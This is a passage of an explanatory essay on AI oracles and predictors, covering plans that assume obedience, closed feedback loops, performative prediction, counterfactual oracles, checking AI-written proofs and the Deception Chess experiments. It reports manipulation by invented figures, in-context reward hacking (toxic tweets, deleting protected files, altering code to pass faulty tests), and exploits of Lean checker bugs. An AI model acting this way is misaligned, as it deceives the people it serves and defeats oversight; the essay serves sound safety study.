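The yes-or-no limit doesn't slow the hourly method. The engineer can ask whether one option is more likely than another to keep the town dry, then compare the better one with the next. Finding the best of ten options takes nine comparisons, so 50 hours take 450 questions, fewer than the 500 probabilities she needed before. Genewein and colleagues point out that an agent limited to text has reduced "action-bandwidth". Yes-or-no answers reduce it much further, but choosing one of ten options an hour requires very little.

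### Plans that assume obedience

If the engineer asks for a whole plan instead, somebody has to decide whether the oracle should consider how likely people are to follow it. The planning oracle that Yudkowsky describes assumes that they will, and picks the plan with the highest value of

E[*U* | do(plan), humans obey],

where *U* measures how good the result is, E stands for its expected value, and do(plan) means that the oracle outputs that plan. An agent that could act only through text would maximise

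E[*U* | do(plan)],

which takes into account that people may ignore what they read.

Suppose that the town council has to approve the plan, and that a plan it ignores is worth nothing.

| Plan | Value if the council complies | Chance that it complies | Score assuming obedience | Score by actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evacuate every low-lying street tonight | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| B: raise the levee and move only the hospital | 60 | 90% | 60 | 54 |
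| A, with an invented death toll | 100 | 60% | 100 | 60 |

An oracle that assumes the council will obey picks plan A, which the council will probably reject. An oracle that scores plans by their actual effects picks plan B if it words its advice honestly, because plan B scores 54 and plan A scores 20. Most people would call this the more practical advice. But this oracle can get a higher score by printing plan A with an invented death toll that frightens the council into agreeing. Assuming obedience removes the reward for lying, because plan A then scores 100 with or without the false figure. The assumption had the same effect in Grace's plan-searching tool.

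An oracle that assumes obedience can still give bad advice. A council might start an evacuation, then give up and leave families stuck on a flooded road. If that happened 80% of the time and was worth −50, the true expected value of plan A would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20, but the oracle would still recommend it. To guard against this, the engineer can ask separately how good each plan would be if the council followed it through, what would happen if it gave up halfway, and how likely it is to finish, then calculate the expected value herself. The oracle supplies realistic figures but isn't rewarded for choosing words that change them.

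The formula, as written, also treats obedience as evidence about the world, like the sandbags in the old records. People rarely leave their homes unless they can see the water rising, so if they obey an order to leave, that is evidence of a severe flood. An oracle that used the formula literally would judge evacuation by how well it works in severe floods, where leaving is most useful, and could overrate it for an ordinary one. Putting obedience inside the do( ) as well would avoid this, because the oracle would then assume compliance without inferring anything about how severe the flood is.

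### One plan or a closed loop

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a predictor with no memory between questions, so the same query always gets the same answer. But the engineer provides a memory whenever she pastes in the history, and the paper concedes that this could turn the predictor into an agent. It warns about bad actors, but also says that a user could do this "inadvertently" by building a system that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers. Supplying new observations as well could add situational awareness, meaning the system's knowledge of its own place in the world.

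They also see risks in asking for a plan without any loop. Picking plans with a high probability might work much like maximising a reward, even with no reward function. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plan might exploit a loophole in them. Their main technical remedy is a second copy of the predictor that blocks questions and answers it rates as too dangerous, though they add that technical measures need support from laws and treaties.

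In their later design, Bengio and colleagues allow agency to come from audited code or "external human processes", which would include the engineer. Their guardrail works poorly in a flood, though, because it assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. If the river is rising and the AI withholds its answer, the town could lose its last chance to open the spillway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations like this need a separate analysis.

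There are good reasons to agree with the forum participant who found asking for a plan much less worrying than building a loop. If each of a plan's 50 steps independently has a 95% chance of going as expected, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A fixed plan also can't respond if the owner of the quarry doesn't want it flooded and padlocks the gates. In a loop, the engineer reports the padlock and the next answer takes it into account. The loop can get results that people are trying to prevent, even if the predictor inside it has no stake in the outcome.

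However, a plan can include steps that the engineer would never have put on her own list, such as installing a program on the pump controllers and leaving it running. That program would then act on the pumps without her. A single question can also set off a long process before any answer appears. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* describes oracles that break a goal into parts, write their own intermediate questions, revise their plans and decide when to stop. The person who asked may see only a response, as with a simpler oracle.

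So whether the plan or the loop is more worrying depends on where the options come from. If both use the engineer's own list, the loop is more worrying because it can adapt to opposition. But an open-ended plan full of unfamiliar steps seems more worrying than 500 forecasts about sandbags and spillways, since she may not understand what she is agreeing to. Hourly policy queries with no list have both problems, because the oracle can suggest unfamiliar steps and adjust them whenever someone gets in the way. They do give the engineer 50 chances to refuse, provided she can tell when she should.

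## What feeding results back does

When the flood engineer reports the padlock on the quarry gates, her report can shape later advice in two ways, either of which can push events in a direction nobody chose. It stays in the conversation and guides the next answer within the hour, without changing the model. The developers may also collect it, along with many other people's reports, and train the next version of the model on it, which takes longer but affects everyone who uses that version.

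### Results that return to the conversation

Suppose a founder asks a model for a social media post, publishes it, reports how many replies it got and asks for a better one. If angry posts attract more replies, the posts may be much angrier after ten rounds, even if the model isn't trying to make them so. Her only measure of improvement is the number of replies, which doesn't account for the customers she has offended.

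Pan and colleagues named this effect *in-context reward hacking* in 2024. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score didn't intend. Here it happens within the text the model is working from, without any training. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the original findings. GPT-4, running a Twitter account with the goal of raising engagement, wrote increasingly toxic tweets, and an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. Under *LCO*'s definition, in-context reward hacking has occurred when the record of actions and results up to round *t* is more helpful but less safe than the first round.

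Wan and colleagues then reran the tweet task on four models. Each model revised its tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging, and the researchers checked whether toxicity tended to rise from round to round. They also gave the models practical tasks with simulated tools and used GPT-4 to flag unsafe behaviour. The second figure in each cell shows the result with a safeguard the researchers designed.

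| Model | Runs in which toxicity rose | Rate of unsafe behaviour with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5%, then 46.2% | 31.7%, then 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0%, then 36.7% | 22.2%, then 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8%, then 42.9% | 21.5%, then 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0%, then 52.6% | 33.1%, then 6.3% |

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the first figure for GPT-3.5 means little by itself. However, a test that accounted for the strength of each trend did find a significant rise. The results for the other three models are much clearer. But GPT-3.5 judged how engaging the tweets were, so the experiment shows what models do when they pursue a score, not how real readers would have responded.

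The safeguard makes the model write three to five specific rules before it acts, such as leaving protected files alone. The model then generates several candidates, combines and alters them, and picks one that balances safety with effectiveness. If every candidate breaks the rules, it stops. The safeguard helped a great deal with harms that people had thought to measure, but it would help the founder less if neither she nor the model foresaw which customers would take offence.

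All four models date from 2024 or earlier. *COBALT* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which models wrote programs and received feedback from tests that were sometimes wrong. The models could change their code but not the tests, and even the latest models of early 2026 often altered their programs to satisfy the faulty feedback. Greater ability doesn't remove this problem, because a model that gets its information only from reports has limited ways to tell a bad report from a good one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that an agent's actions change the input it receives next, which gives it repeated chances to exploit a small flaw in its instructions.

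An operator who publishes the posts herself is well placed to notice the change of tone if she reads them and doesn't just count the replies. Consequence-invariant training is no substitute for reading them. She could repeatedly ask a perfectly disinterested Predictor which of ten drafts would get the most replies and publish the winner, and the posts could become just as angry.

### Results that become training data

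A forecast can also change the data that developers use to train the next forecaster. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the records seem to confirm the original estimate.

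A bank run is an extreme example of this. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors who read a high figure withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance once depositors have read it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% |
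| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% |

The forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are *fixed points*, meaning they remain true after people have read them. A forecaster can publish either 5% or 95% and be accurate, but the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 5% and probably collapse if it is 95%. By choosing which to publish, the forecaster influences whether the bank survives, without lying.

Forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally accurate in expectation, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other. With the squared penalty from the example of the patient who wanted the cheapest cure, the expected penalty at a fixed point *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for both. If the upper fixed point were 97% instead, its penalty would be 0.0291, and the forecast that ruins the bank would score better.

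Retraining can determine the outcome without anyone noticing. For example, the forecaster might cover many similar banks, and its first version might give each a 40% chance of failing. If about 30% of the banks then fail, the developers retrain it to predict 30%. Later versions predict 20% and then 10%, and settle near 5%. If the first version predicts 60%, later versions predict 70%, 80% and 90%, and settle near 95%. The developers retrain the forecaster in the same sensible way each time, but an early error determines whether most of the banks fail.

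Perdomo and colleagues write this procedure as

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = argmin_*θ* E[loss(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ),

where *θ* stands for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*ₜ) for the data that the world produces when people act on version *t*. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own consequences leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible loss once its influence is counted. These can be different models, which Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

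To put numbers on their example, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, since 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. But a forecaster could lower the expected penalty from 0.1875 to about 0.1833 by saying 83%. Heads would then come up only about 77% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong, but the coin would be more predictable.

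In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes this gap as small as desired, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

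Retraining doesn't always settle, either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have only small effects on the world. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that breaks the second condition. The unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and only 20% die, so retraining lowers the forecast. They then lose the care and 90% die, so retraining raises the forecast again, and no forecast is a fixed point. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't get the care.

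A model can stabilize and still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that search for stable models end up at the model with the highest loss, once its influence on the data is counted.

### Whether a forecaster would use its influence

Drifting towards 95% because of an early error is different from picking 95% because it scores well. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a short story about a machine built only to forecast accurately that ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that shares will rise, they rise. Readers disagreed about whether a real system would exploit this by default.

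Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the question in experiments on very simple systems. They were concerned that a program that recommends news can predict clicks better either by learning what its users like or by changing who its users are and what they like. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the training method leads the system to behave as though it didn't.

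In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers at every step. Both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But if the system guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easy to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, so it lowers the total error if it removes more than that from the error on the second.

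Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test because they did not use this opportunity. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This often produced systems that made the bad guess, because selection favoured the later benefits of that guess, even though the measure of success had not changed. In a second test, a system played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its designers had set it to consider only the current round, in which betrayal always scores higher, yet some training methods taught it to cooperate, which improved its score in the next round.

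In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training likewise produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that no system would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These experiments are small, and the news simulation was built so that recommendations could change users' interests. They still support the rule in Bengio and colleagues' design against releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. A company that did this would be running a slow form of population-based training on its customers, though it probably wouldn't think of it as training.

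### The oracle scored on unread answers

Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for influencing people. In the version that he developed with O'Rourke, a random event occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. An automated system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Its reward is therefore

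*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*. The best answer is the one that would be accurate if nobody read it. The oracle gains nothing by frightening depositors, since it earns a reward only when they can't see its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8 once people read the forecast. To be correct after people read it, the forecast would have had to be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that nobody read.

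Heitzig objects that anyone reading the answer already knows its premise is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. This is a serious problem for a depositor who wants to know what will happen to the bank, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An engineer who asks whether a dam will burst wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and will be glad to prove the forecast wrong.

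The design also limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. Asking for a plan is even harder, because if the oracle's advice for the next hour is erased, the engineer can't follow it and the automated system has no result to score.

The oracle doesn't choose among the fixed points, but somebody still decides whether to publish its forecast, and that decision can change the bank's chance of failing. Suppose the chance would be 20% if nobody saw a forecast, and publishing that figure would lower it to 10%. If the chance were 60% instead, publishing that figure would raise it to 70%. Whoever publishes the forecast can't tell from the oracle's answer alone whether doing so will raise or lower the chance.

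### Choosing among forecasts that come true

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to take the effects of publication into account without gaining anything from them. They treat each published answer as an intervention, using the same do( ) notation as for the sandbags. The Predictor estimates how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 5%, if it publishes 20%, and so on. In effect it fills in the right-hand column of the bank table. A published forecast *q* is consistent if

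*q* = *Q*(failure | do(publish *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate. Because later datasets may record what happened afterwards, a new version still learns from a world that the old one helped to shape. But the new version should be better able to recognise that influence, because its training also covers questions about the effects of publishing. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding simple, deliberately created cases in which a forecast changes the outcome.

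If several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold selects one using written and audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. For the bank, that means publishing 5%. The people who write and approve the criteria therefore make the remaining choice, and others can inspect it. But once depositors learn that the system is set up to select reassuring answers, they may stop believing them, and 5% might no longer be a fixed point.

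When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In Hudson's intensive care unit, that forecast is 70%, and the patients don't get the extra care. A forecast of 70% leads to 90% mortality, a gap of 20 points, while anything higher leads to 20% mortality, a gap of more than 50. The guardrail might not block the 70% forecast either, since publishing nothing could also leave the patients without the care. Under a criterion that put survival first, the scaffold would publish 71%, which would save most of the patients but be badly wrong as a forecast. The auditors would have to decide in advance whether survival or accuracy mattered more.

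Heitzig would rather not have the system choose a single number. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed rule. Suppose that the reader may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. The set *C* is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result:

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*},

where *f*(*C*′) is the chance of the event if people act on the part *C*′. The empty part counts as no answer, so the set always includes what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest set of this kind, and proposes reporting that one.

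If the answer has to be an interval, it is often easy to calculate. One end is the baseline, which is the chance of failure if no forecast is published. The other is the fixed point reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and correcting it. For a bank with a baseline of 20% and a fixed point of 5%, the interval is 5% to 20%. This calculation assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of failure, and that the reaction to a published range stays within the range of reactions to its individual values.

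The smallest set leaves out fixed points that this process would never reach. In Heitzig's example, a founder's chance of success has fixed points at 10%, 80% and 90%, and the silent baseline is 40%. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some isolated points up to 40%, so the founder never learns that a confident forecast could have come true. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that includes every fixed point, but here it runs from 10% to 90%, so she learns very little from it.

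Heitzig calls the choice between these versions a real modelling decision. The designers make it, and they also decide to allow only intervals. The oracle then has nothing left to select, but the reader still has to act on a range. Heitzig also leaves open how the oracle would learn *f*, since people's reactions can be observed only for the answer it actually gave.

### Asking about actions instead

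Another approach is to ask about each possible action, as the flood engineer did with her ten options. The hospital could ask for the chance of death with extra care and without it. Each question then specifies how people respond, so the forecast no longer changes the correct answer. But Hudson points out that the predictor can still influence which action people choose.

If the predictor honestly answers 20% with care and 90% without, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely gives 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 95% figure is false, because no patient receives the care. Reporting results can correct a forecast about an action only if somebody has taken that action.

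Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the other. Making patients' deaths more predictable would improve both predictors' accuracy equally, so neither would score higher. The hospital judges each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts for it. If one predictor deliberately misreports the effect of the care, the other can forecast 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the results expose the false forecast. The doctors keep the final choice, and nobody has to write down in advance how much every outcome is worth.

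In a toy environment, training predictors this way improved their accuracy and could remove manipulation they had already learned. Hudson's main proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors may share a mistake, especially if they are copies of the same model, and then neither could correct the other.

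## Whether people can check what they are asked to carry out

The flood engineer can read an oracle's plan and reject it before she carries it out. That protects the town only if she can tell a good plan from a bad one, and people disagree about how often an operator can do this when the oracle knows more than the operator does.

One side argues from the fact that an answer is often much easier to check than to find. In the logic problem 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false", and at least one of them must hold. The question is whether any combination of true and false satisfies every clause. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than a million trillion trillion. But if an oracle names one that works, a person can confirm it by going through the clauses once. On this view, an operator's approval is a meaningful check on a plan even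 when the operator could never have written it.

In the same problem, if the oracle answers that no combination works, nobody knows a comparably quick way to check that in general. Similarly, the engineer may be able to confirm that a plan would lower the river at the bridge, but to confirm that it has no harmful side effects, she would have to rule out every way it could go wrong.

Yudkowsky took the opposing side in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He argued that an AI whose plans could save the world when people's own plans could not would search options that people never consider and rely on facts they don't know, so they could not work out the results of its plans. He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who studies every part of a correct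 design for an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why the air comes out cold. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, he argued, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field.

Both sides could be right about different tasks, and whether people can check an answer depends largely on what counts as a check. An operator can read the answer and understand it, have a machine verify a proof, test the result, or trust the answer because earlier ones were good.

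### Reading and understanding

Mathematics is a good test of whether people can check an AI's answer by reading it, because AI systems now prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs for a fixed *δ* above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later gave a value of 0.014 for *δ*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. Nobody had found the arrangements in 80 years, but experts could follow the proof once they had it, much as the optimistic side would predict.

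Experts have limited time, though. Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one night in October, solving 372 major open problems. Bill Gasarch wrote in the same blog's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite one of them more clearly. A reader who finds the new version convincing has good reason to believe the theorem, but hasn't checked the original manuscript.

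A proof is also unusually well suited to being checked by reading, since everything a reader needs to judge it is on the page or in earlier mathematics. The flood plan depends on the river, the gates and the owner of the quarry, so the engineer could understand every sentence of it and still not know that someone has padlocked the gates.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A program called a kernel can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it.

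In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is. The hypothesis was that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2^(*cn*). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes time

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

and for any *c* this exponent eventually falls below *cn*. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI had published a Lean proof, Anthropic had released its own paper, and two researchers had already posted simpler versions.

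A month later OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, is at most a polynomial in its number of dimensions and sides. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. According to an answer Huiberts got from an AI, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Nobody could build that shape in a computer and count its edges, so people can check the result by proof but not by testing.

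In both cases, people believed the result before they understood it. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, a month after the announcements. Kalai (2026) mentions in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming. Kalai led an online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but it did not settle the question.

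These cases count against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's claim, because people can confirm that the theorems are true without being able to find the proofs themselves. But Yudkowsky was writing about plans that take effect in the world, and what happens there affects whether a theorem is useful, though not whether it is true. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Huiberts points out that practical versions of the simplex method, the standard technique that the Hirsch conjecture was about, don't move from corner to corner in the way the theory assumes. So an operator with a proved plan would still have to ask whether the mathematical model fits the town.

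Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the Lean statement correct, though it gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Checking the statement takes far less reading than checking the whole proof. noze notes that a reader checking the translation of one 249-page release has only twelve statements to go through.

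Checking only the statement, not the proof, saves even more reading for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof Claude wrote out in Lean in a project that began in August 2026. The Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, according to Anthropic. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 451 days to read it. But the theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.

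Approval from Lean doesn't extend to the explanation that accompanies a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true all along, but a user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

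Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. In one place the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They say that Lean didn't check the written proof, but they don't claim that it is wrong. Similarly, an operator could read a clear explanation of a plan and carry it out when a machine had verified a different version.

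Translation can also make a checker too strict. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and judges them. Experts reviewed 137 of the proofs and found 56 fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs. It rarely passed a flawed one. If a similar checker screened flood plans, the engineer might lose hours investigating false alarms.

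The checking software can have faults of its own. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted at length by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was reported on 28 July and fixed an hour later. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

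In September, the security company Trail of Bits used a flaw outside the kernel of the proof assistant Lean to make it display blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a flaw, but a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something is more likely to find one, just as models learned to satisfy faulty tests when they could see only the test results.

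### Testing the result

Most software has no one-line statement of everything it should do, so programmers check it by running it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Reading the original's 535,000 or so lines at one line a second for eight hours a day would take nearly 19 days, longer than the translation took.

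A translated program is easier to test than a new one because testers can compare its output with the original's. If the two respond differently to the same input, something has probably gone wrong. But tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A program can pass every test and still fail under an unusual load or have a security hole. The comparison also won't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

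Testing can also work when nobody understands why an answer should be right. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People who asked why it would work could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the oracle described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by the company's general-purpose models. About 11% bound their targets, according to the news site UA.News.

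Yudkowsky's point about inspection holds up well here, since about 89% of the designs failed even though people and models had thought them worth testing. It just didn't matter much. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has a chance of

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

of finding at least one that works. The failures cost some time and materials. Binding is a long way from curing cancer, though. These tests don't show whether a protein also attaches to something it shouldn't, or what it does to a patient over ten years. Later trials can answer some of those questions, but the last of them have to take place in people.

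### Trusting a record

Fortnow asked in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record. He thought researchers overvalued learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Much of the trust in Lean also rests on its track record rather than on an understanding of how it works. Gasarch thinks that record is good, but he calls AI-written proofs on this scale "uncharted territory".

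A model's track record matters more when there is no other check on its answer. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". A researcher who builds on one of those results without reading the proof is trusting it because the model's other proofs held up.

Even a spotless record gives limited assurance. Suppose an oracle has answered 300 questions without a serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for questions like those. But she may have consulted the oracle because this flood is unlike any the town has seen, in which case the
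record may not apply.

A person's record is informative partly because a mistake would damage it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler, and that a model, unlike a colleague, doesn't risk its reputation by being wrong. An adviser that did care about its reputation could still be dangerous, because it might give good advice until the stakes were high enough to make a lie worthwhile.

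### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Some forum users tested this with people. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player faces a computer opponent and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly want the weak player to lose. The organisers chose an opponent stronger than the player but weaker than the advisers, so that good advice could decide the game. They have published two games.

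| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to the game and unsure of chess notation |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | Roughly 1900 |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, probably about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used | About 2.5 of 3 hours | A little over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest one | Sure that one of the liars was lying |

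Alex knew that most of his three advisers were lying, and he won without working out whom to trust. He concentrated on judging the moves, treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky. He could see that many suggestions were good even though he would not have considered them himself, and he found judging a move much easier than coming up with one. His experience directly supports the optimistic side.

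The liars also had bad luck. One of them, Aphyer, planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that he never had a real chance to do so. On move 21 the honest adviser supported an attractive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex played something safer, and a chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Alex also turned down a sound sacrifice that the honest adviser suggested, because it looked suspicious.

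In the second game, a liar named Blake suggested that Max capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. Short of time, Max took the rook at once, lost his queen on the next move, and was checkmated 11 moves later. He said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. Max lost even though he had identified the liar, and a player who trusted a liar won, which suggests that judging advisers and judging advice are separate skills.

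The organisers noted that the advisers in the second game had little chance to discuss exact sequences of moves with Max, so they had to argue from general strategy. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better. Readers disagreed about whether Max's trouble with notation spoiled the experiment. One argued that it belonged in the experiment, because a good adviser to a confused person has to prevent that kind of mistake.

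The first game shows that an operator can sometimes benefit from advice beyond their own ability, even when most of it comes from people trying to mislead them. The two games can't show how quickly judgement fails as the gap in skill grows, because the players, advisers and opponents all changed between them.

### When one trial is too many

An operator who can check only some of the time still removes some bad advice. Suppose that one plan in ten would do serious harm, and that the flood engineer rejects 60% of the harmful plans but also 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 plans she approves 4 harmful ones and 81 good ones, so about 4.7% of the plans she carries out are harmful. Her judgement has cut the rate by more than half. But if she approves 50 such plans, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is

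1 − 0.953⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91.

Whether a person's check is good enough depends on the task. A founder buying a domain name can check the price and spelling before she pays, and mistakes rarely get through. A mathematician can likewise check a formal proof, as long as it proves the right statement.

The founder can check an advertisement mostly after it runs. She can't tell from reading it whether it will pay for itself, but she can spend $10, count the sales and report them before spending more. No single failure would ruin her, so a closed loop suits this kind of task, and a failure rate of 4.7% would be tolerable.

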